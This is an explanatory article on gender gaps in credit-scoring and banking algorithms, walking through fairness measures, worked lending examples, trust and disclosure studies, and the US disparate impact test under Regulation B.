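# Gender disparities in credit and banking algorithms, and what disclosing them does to customers' trust

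## How financial algorithms can treat women and men differently

Banks, card companies and online lenders use algorithms to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, and to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. Similar software recommends investments and flags payments that look fraudulent. Even when a system doesn't receive the customer's gender, its results can differ for women and men. One group may get fewer approvals, more expensive loans or lower returns. Researchers study whether this happens in practice and how customers respond when shown figures on these differences, particularly whether they trust the system less or stop using it.

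These systems are now common. According to *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 54 per cent of the financial firms that answered its survey were at least piloting artificial intelligence (AI) to model credit risk, and 57 per cent to detect fraud.

### From application to offer

A woman who applies online for a three-year personal loan of $9,000 supplies some data herself, such as her income, her job and the sum she wants. More comes from her credit report, a credit bureau's record of her borrowing. *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, lists the information that scoring models usually use from that report: whether she has paid her bills on time, how much she owes, how long she has held her accounts, how much of her available credit she uses, what new credit she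 has applied for, and any debt collection, foreclosure or bankruptcy.

A scoring model turns these data into an estimate of risk. Its developers start with past borrowers whose repayment they already know, and search for the combination of inputs that best separates those who repaid from those who defaulted, or stopped paying. The finished model applies that combination to the new applicant. The result may be a score, typically between 300 and 850 in the United States, or a probability, such as a 7 per cent chance that she will default. She has no single score, because it varies with the model, the source of the data and even the day.

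The lender approves her if the estimated risk falls below its cut-off, then sets a price. Charging riskier borrowers more is called risk-based pricing, and the CFPB's *What is risk-based pricing?* lists credit score, employment status, income and outstanding debts among the main factors. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a large US online lender that estimates what share of the loan it will fail to recover and aims for a return that rises with that expected loss. On a credit card, the score also helps determine the credit limit.

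An error in the risk estimate therefore affects every later decision. An applicant whose risk the model overestimates may not get the loan, or may get it and overpay every month. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, note that disparities can appear in refusals, interest rates, credit limits (the subject of well-known complaints about the Apple Card) or demands for guarantees, both at the first application and when a customer refinances or asks for a higher limit.

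The online lender in the study by Coots and colleagues approves and prices loans with no human involvement. By contrast, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, a European Central Bank (ECB) summary of what 13 banks told their supervisor, reports that AI credit scores mostly supported a human decision, although banks sometimes automated small retail loans. When an employee makes the final decision, a gap between women and men may come from the employee, the model or both.

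Other banking decisions are also based on predictions from data. A robo-adviser is a program that estimates what suits a customer and recommends savings or investments. *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (Draws, Szlávik and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical robo-adviser that steers women towards safer investments than men, so women earn less. Fraud models check transactions as they happen and raise alerts, which investigators at the ECB's 13 banks then follow up. If such a model wrongly flagged women's payments more often than men's, women would spend more time waiting for their money.

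### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as gender. The Federal Reserve Board's commentary on Regulation B, the US rule against credit discrimination, gives the example of a lender that provides fuller information to men than to women in a similar position. Treatment can be disparate even if the lender does not intend to discriminate. A scoring model that awarded points for being male would be an even clearer example.

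Disparate impact comes from a rule that does not mention gender. The same commentary describes a lender that requires a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit. Fewer women than men may earn enough to qualify, so the lender may reject women at a higher rate. If income demonstrably predicts repayment for that amount of credit, the rule is probably permissible. In law, the term covers only differences that lack such a sufficient justification, while statisticians use it more loosely, often for any sizeable difference in outcomes. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), rejects disparate-impact claims under the main US statute on credit discrimination.

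### How gender enters a gender-blind model

A gender-blind model does not take the applicant's gender as an input, but other inputs, such as occupation, carry some of the same information. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) used loan listings that did not record gender, so it inferred gender from occupation, counting borrowers as women if more than 75 per cent of the people in their occupation were female and as men if fewer than 25 per cent were. A scoring model that uses occupation can separate women from men in much the same way without anyone intending it. Where more women than men work part-time, a model that marks down part-time earnings will also lower more women's scores. This is one reason why Regulation B forbids lenders to penalise applicants because their only earnings come from a part-time job.

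Ordinary credit data can partly reveal a customer's gender even after the gender column is removed. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) removed gender from the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers and trained models to predict it from the remaining columns. Their best result was an AUC of 0.65, meaning that, given one woman and one man at random, the model would rate the woman as more likely to be female 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Age was the most useful predictor, followed by marital status. Among the purely financial columns, the credit limit and the latest bill were the most useful. This signal is modest and need not lead to a gap in how women and men are treated. The models the researchers built to predict default from the same data passed all three of the standard fairness checks they applied,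 although they regard the signal as proof of hidden discrimination.

A lender also can't simply delete every proxy, an input that stands in for a protected characteristic. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, point out that it is hard to define which proxies are problematic. One proposal they discuss, which concerns race and ethnicity, would reject an input that still correlates with the group after the analyst removes the part that reflects credit risk. This test may still miss inputs that reveal the group only in combination, and flexible models are good at finding such combinations. When Hurlin and colleagues tested scoring models on a set of retail borrowers, most models passed their fairness tests once gender was removed, but some highly non-linear ones still failed.

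A gap can also arise when the training data contain few women. *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning* (2020) uses a public set of 597 loan applications, 113 from women and 484 from men. A model fitted to such records mostly reflects how men's circumstances relate to repayment. If a short time in the current job signals risk for most men but often follows maternity leave for women, the model will estimate risk for both mainly from the men's pattern.

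Past lending decisions can also make a model treat women and men differently. If developers train it to imitate earlier approvals, it will tend to reproduce the prejudices of the staff who made them. If they train it on repayment instead, it can learn only from people who were given loans, a problem that Hurlin and colleagues discuss as "selective labels". This can even favour women. If loan officers once held women to a stricter standard, only the safest women got loans, so the records show women repaying unusually well, and a model that picks up gender through other inputs may now favour them.

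Algorithms do not automatically inherit human biases. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, studied an Asian micro-lender whose employees manually decided whether to approve loans averaging about $450. The employees favoured women, partly from preference and partly because of what they believed about women's repayment. Machine-learning models trained on the lender's data reduced both biases. Unlike in most research on loan records, the researchers could observe repayment by people the employees would have rejected, because the lender had approved every applicant for a time.

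A gap can arise even when the data are plentiful and free of prejudice. For example, women might repay slightly more often than men with the same income, debts and credit history, for reasons the permitted inputs don't record. A gender-blind model would still have to give a woman and a man with identical files the same score. Because that score averages across the two, it would tend to overstate women's risk and understate men's, and women would pay part of the cost of men's defaults.

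Coots and colleagues found evidence of this at the online lender. Women and men paid almost the same average interest rate (19.6 and 19.7 per cent), but women defaulted slightly less often than men charged the same rate. The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a gender-blind substitute on the same inputs. It was accurate for men but slightly overestimated women's risk of default. Adding gender to the model corrected the error, which would let a lender match prices to risk, but the law forbids this as disparate treatment.

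### Why a gap alone does not show unfairness

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true risk of default and lends to anyone below 10 per cent. Among the women who qualify, half have a 2 per cent risk and half an 8 per cent risk. Among the men who qualify, a quarter have a 2 per cent risk and three-quarters an 8 per cent risk. On average, 5 per cent of the women and 6.5 per cent of the men will default, although the lender applied the same standard to everyone. Coots and colleagues call this the problem of inframarginality. Average default rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on where the lender sets the cutoff. Approval rates have the same weakness, because a group with a larger share of applicants above the cutoff will be refused more often.

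Equal approval rates also prove little about whether a lender treats women and men fairly. If women in some market are safer borrowers on the whole and a lender approves 60 per cent of each gender, it must be refusing some women who are safer than some of the men it accepts. Judging a system requires comparing outcomes with creditworthiness, which lenders observe imperfectly.

Lending algorithms can disadvantage either women or men. At the US online lender, women paid more than their risk warranted, while at the Asian micro-lender, creditworthy men were less likely to get a loan than creditworthy women. Which group loses out depends on who applies, which inputs the model uses and how earlier staff behaved, so a finding about one lender is weak evidence about another.

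### Trust, fairness and disclosure

Researchers who study customers' reactions use the word "trust" for different things. Stated trust is what people say when asked. Draws and colleagues, for example, had participants rate their agreement with "In general, the AI advisor can be trusted to make correct recommendations" on a seven-point scale. Behavioural trust is what researchers infer from people's actions. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants answered direct questions about trust and played a game in which they chose how many of 100 points, which converted into money, to send to an AI system. The experimenters tripled these points, and the system decided how many to return. The experimenters measured behavioural trust by the number of points participants sent.

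People's stated trust in a system can differ from how they act. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on decisions that people make with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that somebody may have to rely on a system they distrust. A borrower with only one willing lender is in that position. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which self-reported trust did not reliably predict behaviour. Actions are also ambiguous, since a person who sends few points may simply dislike gambling. Willingness to use a system, which Draws and colleagues measured with a yes-or-no question, falls between stated trust and action because it concerns an action, but saying yes has no consequences.

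Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a system to be, and it need not match any statistical measure. One customer may think a model is fair because it ignores gender, while another may think the same model is unfair because it approves women and men at different rates. Draws and colleagues suggest that fairness is a moral expectation and that trust partly depends on it. If so, learning of a gender gap might lower trust even among customers who benefit from it.

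Group-level disclosure shows customers or the public a system's results separately for women and men. In one version of the table that Draws and colleagues used, men's bank balances grew by 25 per cent a year with the robo-adviser and women's by 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for customers of either gender without it.

The sample refusal notices in Regulation B let a lender tick reasons such as "Length of employment" or "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" without having to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A woman who receives one learns something about her own application but not how other women fared. She could learn that from a table of results by group, but the table would not show whether the lender misjudged her.

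### The kinds of evidence

Some evidence on whether lenders' systems produce gender gaps comes from investigations of individual firms. Investigators can examine internal documents and follow up particular complaints, but a single case is weak evidence of how common a problem is. Researchers can also use loan records to compare predicted with actual repayment across thousands of borrowers. These records often omit the borrower's gender, so Coots and colleagues had to rely on estimates based on first names. The records also usually contain no repayment history for people the lender refused. Experiments that compare loan officers' decisions with those of algorithms can help separate human bias from the model's errors.

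Studying customers' reactions requires other methods. If researchers show randomly assigned groups different figures for the same imaginary bank, they can attribute differences in the answers to the figures, but the participants have no savings at risk. Experiments with real stakes record what people do, though usually in a task much simpler than choosing a bank. Comprehension tests help check the results of both, because a person who misreads a table may lose trust over a gap that does not exist or miss a real one. Surveys and published lending data cover far more people and actual markets, but without a comparison group, researchers cannot use them to separate the effect of disclosure from other changes at the time.

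## How disparate impact is measured

The main measures are easiest to compare using one hypothetical lender. It receives 1,000 loan applications from women and 1,000 from men, all for the same amount, and approves or refuses each one. The example assumes we know whether each applicant would repay, although real lenders don't learn this about the people they refuse.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
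| Would repay | 750 | 700 |
| of these, approved | 450 | 525 |
| Would default | 250 | 300 |
| of these, approved | 30 | 75 |
| All approved | 480 | 600 |

On approval rates alone, the lender narrowly passes the usual test. But among creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay, women are clearly less likely to be approved. The default figures also seem to show a stricter standard for women, although a lender with a single standard could produce the same table.

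### Approval rates

The adverse impact ratio compares the shares of each group that get a loan:

Adverse impact ratio = women's approval rate ÷ men's approval rate = 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80

The benchmark for this ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment regulations. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The lender's ratio is exactly four-fifths, so one fewer approval among the women would put it below the benchmark. According to the National Law Review, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

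A ratio gives no indication of whether a gap could be due to chance. For that, analysts divide the difference in approval rates by its standard error, using the approval rate for all applicants together (0.54):

z = (0.60 − 0.48) ÷ √[0.54 × 0.46 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 5.4

If women and men had the same chance of approval, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in ten million samples. With only 100 applicants of each gender and the same approval rates, z would be 1.7, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. By contrast, a lender that approved 59 per cent of 100,000 women and 60 per cent of 100,000 men would have a z of about 4.6 and a ratio of 0.98, so the gap would almost certainly be real, but small.

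The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. A lender that approves 90 per cent of women and 95 per cent of men has an approval ratio of 0.95, close to parity, but it refuses women twice as often as men. Averages can also hide gaps within a gender. If equal numbers of single and married women apply, and a lender approves 70 per cent of the single women, 50 per cent of the married women and 60 per cent of men, its ratio is 1.00. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, refer to this weakness of group averages as "fairness gerrymandering".

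The ratio also ignores repayment. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticise demographic parity, the requirement that groups have equal approval rates, because a lender can meet it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women. The lender in the example could raise its ratio to 1.00 by approving 120 more women who would all default. They also object that the requirement rules out perfect decisions when groups repay at different rates. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would lend to 750 women and 700 men, and to equalise the rates it would have to reject applicants who would repay or approve some who would default.

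### Creditworthy applicants

Hardt and colleagues propose comparing only people who would repay. Their criterion, equal opportunity, requires the same approval rate for creditworthy members of each group. The equal opportunity gap is the departure from it:

Equal opportunity gap = 450/750 − 525/700 = 60% − 75% = −15 percentage points

A stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. The lender fails this too, since it approves 12 per cent of women who would default (30 of 250) and 25 per cent of men who would (75 of 300).

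The lender passes the four-fifths rule partly because the women repay better than the men, which raises their approval rate and offsets some of their disadvantage. If only 700 of the 1,000 women had been creditworthy, the same share as among the men, and the lender had approved creditworthy and uncreditworthy women at the same rates as now, it would have approved 456 women and failed the rule with a ratio of 0.76.

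The two measures do not always move together in real data either. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested a simple scoring model on 20,000 applications to a Southern European digital lender. For a disadvantaged group defined by ethnic and socioeconomic characteristics, the ratio was 0.67 and the equal opportunity gap was −16.5 percentage points. That ratio is far worse than the invented lender's, but the gap is only slightly larger.

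### Default rates and inframarginality

Analysts can also start from the loans a lender made and ask how many went bad:

Default rate among approved women = 30/480 = 6.25%

Default rate among approved men = 75/600 = 12.5%

Comparing default rates among the women and men a bank accepts is a version of the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for lending. If the bank holds women to a higher standard, the women it accepts should default less often than the men. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) note in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that this test can mislead because a default rate averages over everyone accepted, not just the riskiest applicants the lender would still accept. This problem is called inframarginality.

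Two quite different lenders could have produced the figures in the example. The percentages below are the most accurate estimates of applicants' default risk that anyone could make from the available data.

| | One limit for everyone | A stricter limit for women |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 440 at 5%, 40 at 20% | 480 at 6.25% |
| Women refused | 520 at about 42% | 200 at 15%, 320 at about 59% |
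| Men approved | 300 at 5%, 300 at 20% | 300 at 5%, 300 at 20% |
| Men refused | 400 at about 56% | 400 at about 56% |

Two lenders can have the same default rates even if only one sets a stricter limit for women. The first accepts anyone with a default risk of up to 20 per cent, and the women it approves default less often than the men because few of them are near the limit. The second turns away 200 women with a 15 per cent risk while accepting 300 men with a 20 per cent risk. Each lender approves 480 women, of whom about 30 default, and 600 men, of whom about 75 default. Without estimates of individual risk, an auditor could not tell from the default rates which lender is stricter with women.

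Jung and colleagues cite an analysis of police searches in North Carolina in which inframarginality probably made the outcome test misleading.

The equal opportunity gap is also −15 points in both cases. Under the single limit, the 300 creditworthy women whom the lender refuses belong to a group of 520 with a 42 per cent risk of default, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the 220 who would default. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is unfair. A defender of the lender would say it treats equal risks equally. Hardt and colleagues would still count the gap against the lender, because they want the decision maker, who can collect better data, to bear the burden of uncertainty instead of the applicants.

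### Calibration within each gender

Calibration concerns the risk estimates themselves. A score is calibrated for women if, among women to whom the model gives a 10 per cent risk of default, about 10 per cent do default, and likewise at every other level of risk. In symbols, where s is any predicted risk:

P(default | predicted risk = s, woman) = P(default | predicted risk = s, man) = s

Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of default for each of 400 women and 400 men, and 32 of the women and 40 of the men default. The model is accurate for the men but overestimates the women's risk, which is 8 per cent.

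Some researchers require only the first equality. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, even when the predicted number is wrong for both. She distinguishes this from predictive parity, which requires the same outcome rate in both groups among people on one side of a cut-off. The lender with a single limit could have perfectly calibrated scores and still fail predictive parity, with default rates of 6.25 per cent among approved women and 12.5 per cent among approved men.

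A calibrated score can still conceal discrimination. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) point out in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* that a lender can mix low-risk and high-risk members of a group and give them all an intermediate score. In the example, 25 per cent of the women would default. If the model gave every woman a score of 25 per cent, it would be calibrated for women, but a lender with a 20 per cent limit would refuse them all, including the 440 whose risk is only 5 per cent. An auditor therefore needs to check both whether the model's predictions are right on average and whether it uses the available information equally well for both genders.

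### Why the measures cannot all be equal

It would be convenient if a lender could satisfy all these criteria at once. Usually it can't, because they are linked by arithmetic. Chouldechova derived the link for scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but it holds for any yes-or-no prediction. For lending, let p be the share of a group that would repay (the base rate), and let precision be the share of approved applicants who repay. Then:

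Share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of creditworthy applicants approved

The identity follows from counting loans. Multiplying the last term by p gives good loans as a share of all applicants. Multiplying by (1 − precision)/precision, the number of bad loans for each good one, turns this into bad loans. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of applicants who would default, gives the left-hand side. The example fits:

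Women: 750/250 × 30/450 × 0.60 = 3 × 1/15 × 0.60 = 0.12

Men: 700/300 × 75/525 × 0.75 = 7/3 × 1/7 × 0.75 = 0.25

Now suppose the lender changes its decisions so that it approves 70 per cent of creditworthy applicants of each gender and has a 12.5 per cent default rate on loans to each. It must then approve 525 creditworthy women and 75 women who will default, compared with 490 creditworthy men and 70 men who will default. Those two measures are equal, but the lender approves 30 per cent of the women who would default and 23 per cent of the men who would. Approval rates also differ, at 60 per cent for women and 56 per cent for men.

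If the lender instead approves 70 per cent of applicants who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default, for women and men alike, the default rates on its loans differ again, at 8.7 per cent for women and 10.9 per cent for men. As long as the share of applicants who would default differs between women and men, the lender can equalise both its error rates and the default rates on its loans only if it makes no bad loans or approves nobody who would repay.

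Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores before anyone applies a cut-off. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and people who would default also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups default at the same rate.

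The example shows why. Let the score be the predicted probability of repayment, with an average of x among applicants who would repay and y among those who would default. Calibration requires the average score of each gender to match its repayment rate:

Women: 0.75x + 0.25y = 0.75

Men: 0.70x + 0.30y = 0.70

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the model must give everyone who would repay a score of 1 and everyone who would default a score of 0. An imperfect model can't be calibrated and also give men and women equal average scores both among those who would repay and among those who would default. For instance, if calibrated scores average 0.60 for defaulters of both genders, they must average 0.80 for women who would repay and about 0.74 for men who would repay.

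Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but they do not recommend giving up any particular condition. Becker and colleagues note that ordinary training often produces calibrated scores anyway, especially if the inputs partly reveal group membership, so calibration may require little extra effort from a lender. Unequal error rates mean that the model's mistakes harm one group more than the other. Lenders therefore have reason to check error rates even when a model passes a calibration test, but this doesn't show that they should sacrifice calibration to equalise error rates.

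### Scores and prices

Approval is a yes-or-no outcome, but scores, interest rates and credit limits vary by degree. The usual summary for these is the standardised mean difference:

Standardised mean difference = (women's average − men's average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the average. Analysts commonly pool it across the two groups. If the women in the example have an average credit score of 652, the men an average of 668, and the standard deviation is 80, the difference is −0.20 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, a typical woman scores below about 58 per cent of the men. The same formula works for prices, but a positive result then means that women are worse off. If women pay 20.3 per cent interest on average and men 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points,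 the result is +0.15. Like the adverse impact ratio, the measure does not show whether a difference in risk justifies the gap.

Averages can also hide large differences in who gets a loan. Suppose every woman has a predicted default risk of 10 per cent, while half the men are at 5 per cent and half at 15 per cent. The standardised mean difference is zero. But a lender with a limit of 8 per cent would accept half the men and no women, and one with a limit of 12 per cent would accept all the women and half the men.

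Medina-Olivares and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of scores. Lenders change their cut-offs between products and as economic conditions change, so a model that produces equal approval rates today may not do so next year. They measure the gap between groups with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's distribution. In the example with risks of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, the distance is 5 percentage points. They add this distance as a penalty when training the model, which can sacrifice some accuracy to bring the groups' scores closer together.

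Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, show that dividing the distance by the length of the score range gives the average absolute gap in approval rates over all possible cut-offs. If the cut-off could fall anywhere between 0 and 20 per cent, the average gap in the same example would be 5/20, or 25 percentage points. Half of it would favour men and half women, and the researchers recommend reporting this split. The gap between the groups' average scores, divided by the same range, can never exceed the average approval gap, so comparing average scores can miss a disparity but not overstate it.

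A lender could make the average gap look smaller by stretching the part of the score scale where women and men fare alike. To prevent this, Becker and colleagues also standardise the gap by weighting each cut-off by how many people have scores there, so that it depends only on how the model ranks people. Comparing only people who repaid gives a version of the equal opportunity gap that covers every cut-off.

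The researchers tried this version on 1,000 German loan records with two simple models. When the models used the applicant's sex, the average gap among good borrowers was 8.3 percentage points, almost entirely against women. Without sex as an input, the gap fell to 4.8 points, mostly in women's favour, and could no longer be distinguished from chance. The models ranked borrowers almost equally well. With so few records, the reversal is weak evidence about lending, but reporting only the size of the gap would have hidden it.

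Comparing how well a model ranks people within each gender can miss disparate impact. If a lender subtracted 30 points from every woman's score, the model would rank women against one another exactly as before, but fewer would qualify. Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. It separated high earners from others somewhat better among women than among men, yet at every cut-off it selected a smaller share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

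Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, compare the size of prediction errors instead. They rank everyone from the smallest error to the largest and track how each group's errors accumulate along the ranking. The distance between the resulting curves gives a fairness score, which is 1 when the curves coincide. Two applicants with predicted default risks of 45 and 5 per cent may both get loans. If both default, the prediction for the second applicant was much worse, but approval-based measures don't capture that difference.

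The researchers' raw score can be seriously misleading when one group is small. In a simulation with a 10 per cent minority, they made the predictions for that minority less accurate. With one model, the minority's average error rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the fairness score also rose, from 0.59 to 0.72, wrongly suggesting that the model had become fairer. A separate test, which shuffles the group labels many times and corrects for group size, detected the loss of accuracy. The researchers also tested for racial disparities in 446,902 real mortgage applications from New York, using models that predicted whether the lender had refused each application. The results therefore measure how well the models reproduced lenders' decisions for each group, not how well they predicted default.

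### The profit-based test

Another way to judge prices is to compare the profits on loans to women and men. If a lender prices every loan accurately for its risk and aims for the same expected return on each, the two groups' loans should be about equally profitable. Higher profits on women's loans suggest that women pay too much.

Suppose the invented lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 at 20 per cent interest and recovers nothing after a default. The 450 women who repay return $540,000 on the $480,000 lent to women, a profit of 12.5 per cent. The 525 men who repay return $630,000 on the $600,000 lent to men, a profit of 5 per cent. Women pay the same interest rate as men, but it is higher than their risk as a group warrants. At 12 per cent interest, the lender would also earn 5 per cent on its loans to women.

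For loans with monthly repayments, Coots and colleagues use the internal rate of return. This is the annual discount rate at which the repayments, valued at the time of the loan, add up to the sum lent. They applied the test in their audit of about 80,000 online loans.

Individual pricing protects the test from inframarginality. To earn 5 per cent, the lender must charge about 10.5 per cent interest to someone with a 5 per cent risk and 31.3 per cent to someone with a 20 per cent risk. Any mixture of such loans earns 5 per cent. Under the single limit in the earlier table, women would pay about 12 per cent on average and men about 21 per cent, and the lender would earn the same profit from both groups. Comparing prices alone would make men look disadvantaged, although each price matches the borrower's risk.

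The test is less reliable if the lender wants extra profit for taking risks, since a riskier group should then be more profitable even without discrimination. This could explain a case in which men were both riskier and more profitable, but not the example, in which they are riskier and less profitable. Coots and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the groups' risk as well as their profits.

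Lenders may also charge more to customers who are unlikely to look elsewhere. This would raise profits on those customers' loans even if the risk estimates were accurate. Coots and colleagues treat the resulting difference in profits as a valid finding of the test, because willingness to pay has nothing to do with creditworthiness.

Comparing a lender's profits on women and men does not show whether it refuses creditworthy applicants. If the hypothetical lender charged women 12 per cent interest and men 20 per cent, it would earn 5 per cent on each group and pass this test, but it would still turn away 300 of the 750 creditworthy women.

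### What the records leave out

The example stated whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender would not know. It would know only that it approved 480 women, of whom 450 repaid, and refused 520. If all the refused women would have defaulted, it approved every creditworthy woman. If all would have repaid, it approved 450 of 970, or 46 per cent. For men, the range is 57 to 100 per cent, so the records alone do not show whether creditworthy men or women were approved at a higher rate. Researchers can narrow the range by predicting what refused applicants would have done, but such predictions rely on data from accepted applicants, who may differ from refused ones in ways the data don't capture. Lending to everyone for a time, as the Asian micro-lender did, avoids the problem but costs money.

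Many studies try to separate discrimination from differences in risk by using regression to compare women and men with the same recorded income, credit history and other characteristics. The result depends on which characteristics the researcher controls for. If loan officers consider late payments that the researcher cannot see, and men have more of them, the comparison may suggest discrimination against men where there is none. Jung and colleagues call this omitted-variable bias.

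Adding more controls can create the opposite problem, included-variable bias. Suppose a group of women and men all have a 5 per cent risk of default, and a lender approves 90 per cent of the full-time workers among them but only 40 per cent of the part-time workers. If 80 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women work full-time, the lender approves 80 per cent of the men and 65 per cent of the women. A researcher who controls for working hours will find no gender gap, because the unjustified rule that caused the gap treats women and men with the same hours alike. Coots and colleagues observe that, for the same reason, controlling for every input of a gender-blind model will always show that gender has no effect on its decisions.

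Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression as a solution. An analyst uses all the available information, including gender, to estimate each applicant's risk, then compares approval rates while controlling for that estimate alone. In the example, this would recover the 15-point gap. The estimate has to include gender even if the lender is not allowed to use it, because a gender-blind estimate could overstate women's risk and make harsh treatment of them look justified. Finally, the analyst calculates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both risk and approval to change the conclusion. Applied to data on 2.2 million police stops in New York, the method produced larger estimates of racial gaps in searches than a regression with every available control.

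All these measures require the applicant's gender, which US lenders may not collect for most loans other than mortgages. Auditors often infer it from first names, and their mistakes usually dilute the gap. If they mislabel 10 per cent of each gender at random, the group labelled female will contain 900 women and 100 men:

Measured approval rate, "women" = 0.9 × 48% + 0.1 × 60% = 49.2%

Measured approval rate, "men" = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 48% = 58.8%

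If two gender groups are the same size and a share e of each is mislabelled, the measured difference in approval rates is 1 − 2e times the true difference. For example, if the true approval rates are 60% and 48% and 10% of each group is mislabelled, the measured difference shrinks from 12 to 9.6 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.80 to about 0.84, so a lender on the borderline appears to pass comfortably.

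Errors that are not random can distort the result in either direction. If the auditors mistook 100 women for men and the lender had refused all of them, the ratio would rise to 0.98. If it had approved all of them, the ratio would fall to 0.66.

Coots and colleagues mainly used probabilities instead of fixed gender labels, so a borrower whose name belongs to a woman 80 per cent of the time counts as 0.8 of a woman and 0.2 of a man. This uses the uncertainty in a name but does not remove the dilution. Assigning each borrower the likelier gender gave similar results. The names gave no usable estimate for 17 per cent of the loans. Those borrowers had a default rate of 12.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for women and 11.8 per cent for men, so the people missing from the gender comparison were not a random sample.

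## What the law counts as discrimination in lending

A gap between women's and men's results can start a legal claim, but courts also consider what caused it, whether the lender had a good reason for the practice responsible, and whether a fairer practice would have worked as well. In the United States, these questions form a three-step test for disparate impact. The main federal regulation on credit discrimination has excluded this test since July 2026, but the test still applies to mortgages and under many state laws. The European Union and the United Kingdom have similar rules on what they call indirect discrimination.

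### The three-step test

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has spent less than two years in their current job, and 60 per cent of women but 80 per cent of men meet this requirement. In the first step, the person challenging the lender must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Here the two-year rule clearly causes one, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 (60 divided by 80). This step would be harder if the challenger knew only that the lender approved fewer women overall, because something else might explain the gap.

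The lender then loses the case unless it can justify the practice with evidence. For example, it might produce records showing that 9 per cent of borrowers with less than two years in their job defaulted, compared with 5 per cent of other borrowers with similar incomes and debts.

Even if the lender succeeds, the challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. For example, a rule that counts two years of continuous employment across several jobs and disregards parental leave might predict default equally well while admitting 74 per cent of women and 82 per cent of men. This would raise the ratio to 0.90. No one has to prove at any stage that the lender meant to disadvantage women.

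The third step is especially important for machine-learning models. Developers can often build many models from the same data that are about equally accurate but approve somewhat different people, so a challenger or the lender's own staff can search for one with a smaller gap. It is less clear how much accuracy a lender must give up. Under the old commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means, which suggests that a lender must give up very little accuracy.

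### From *Griggs* to Regulation B

The legal test comes from employment law. Until 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at one of its North Carolina power stations only in the lowest-paid department. When federal law banned job discrimination that year, the company began to require a high-school diploma, passing scores on two general aptitude tests, or both, for better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees hired before the requirement, some without diplomas, were doing the same jobs well.

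In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer could show that they were job-related. *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) added the question of whether less discriminatory alternatives were available. In 1991, Congress wrote the burdens of proof for employment cases into statute.

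Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, initially to prohibit credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. It added race, age and other characteristics in 1976. In its report on the 1976 amendments, a Senate committee stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulations under the Act, relied on this report and a similar one from the House when it put an "effects test" into Regulation B in 1977. The Board later explained in its commentary that even neutral factors in a credit-scoring system could be challenged. The CFPB took over Regulation B in 2011 and kept the test.

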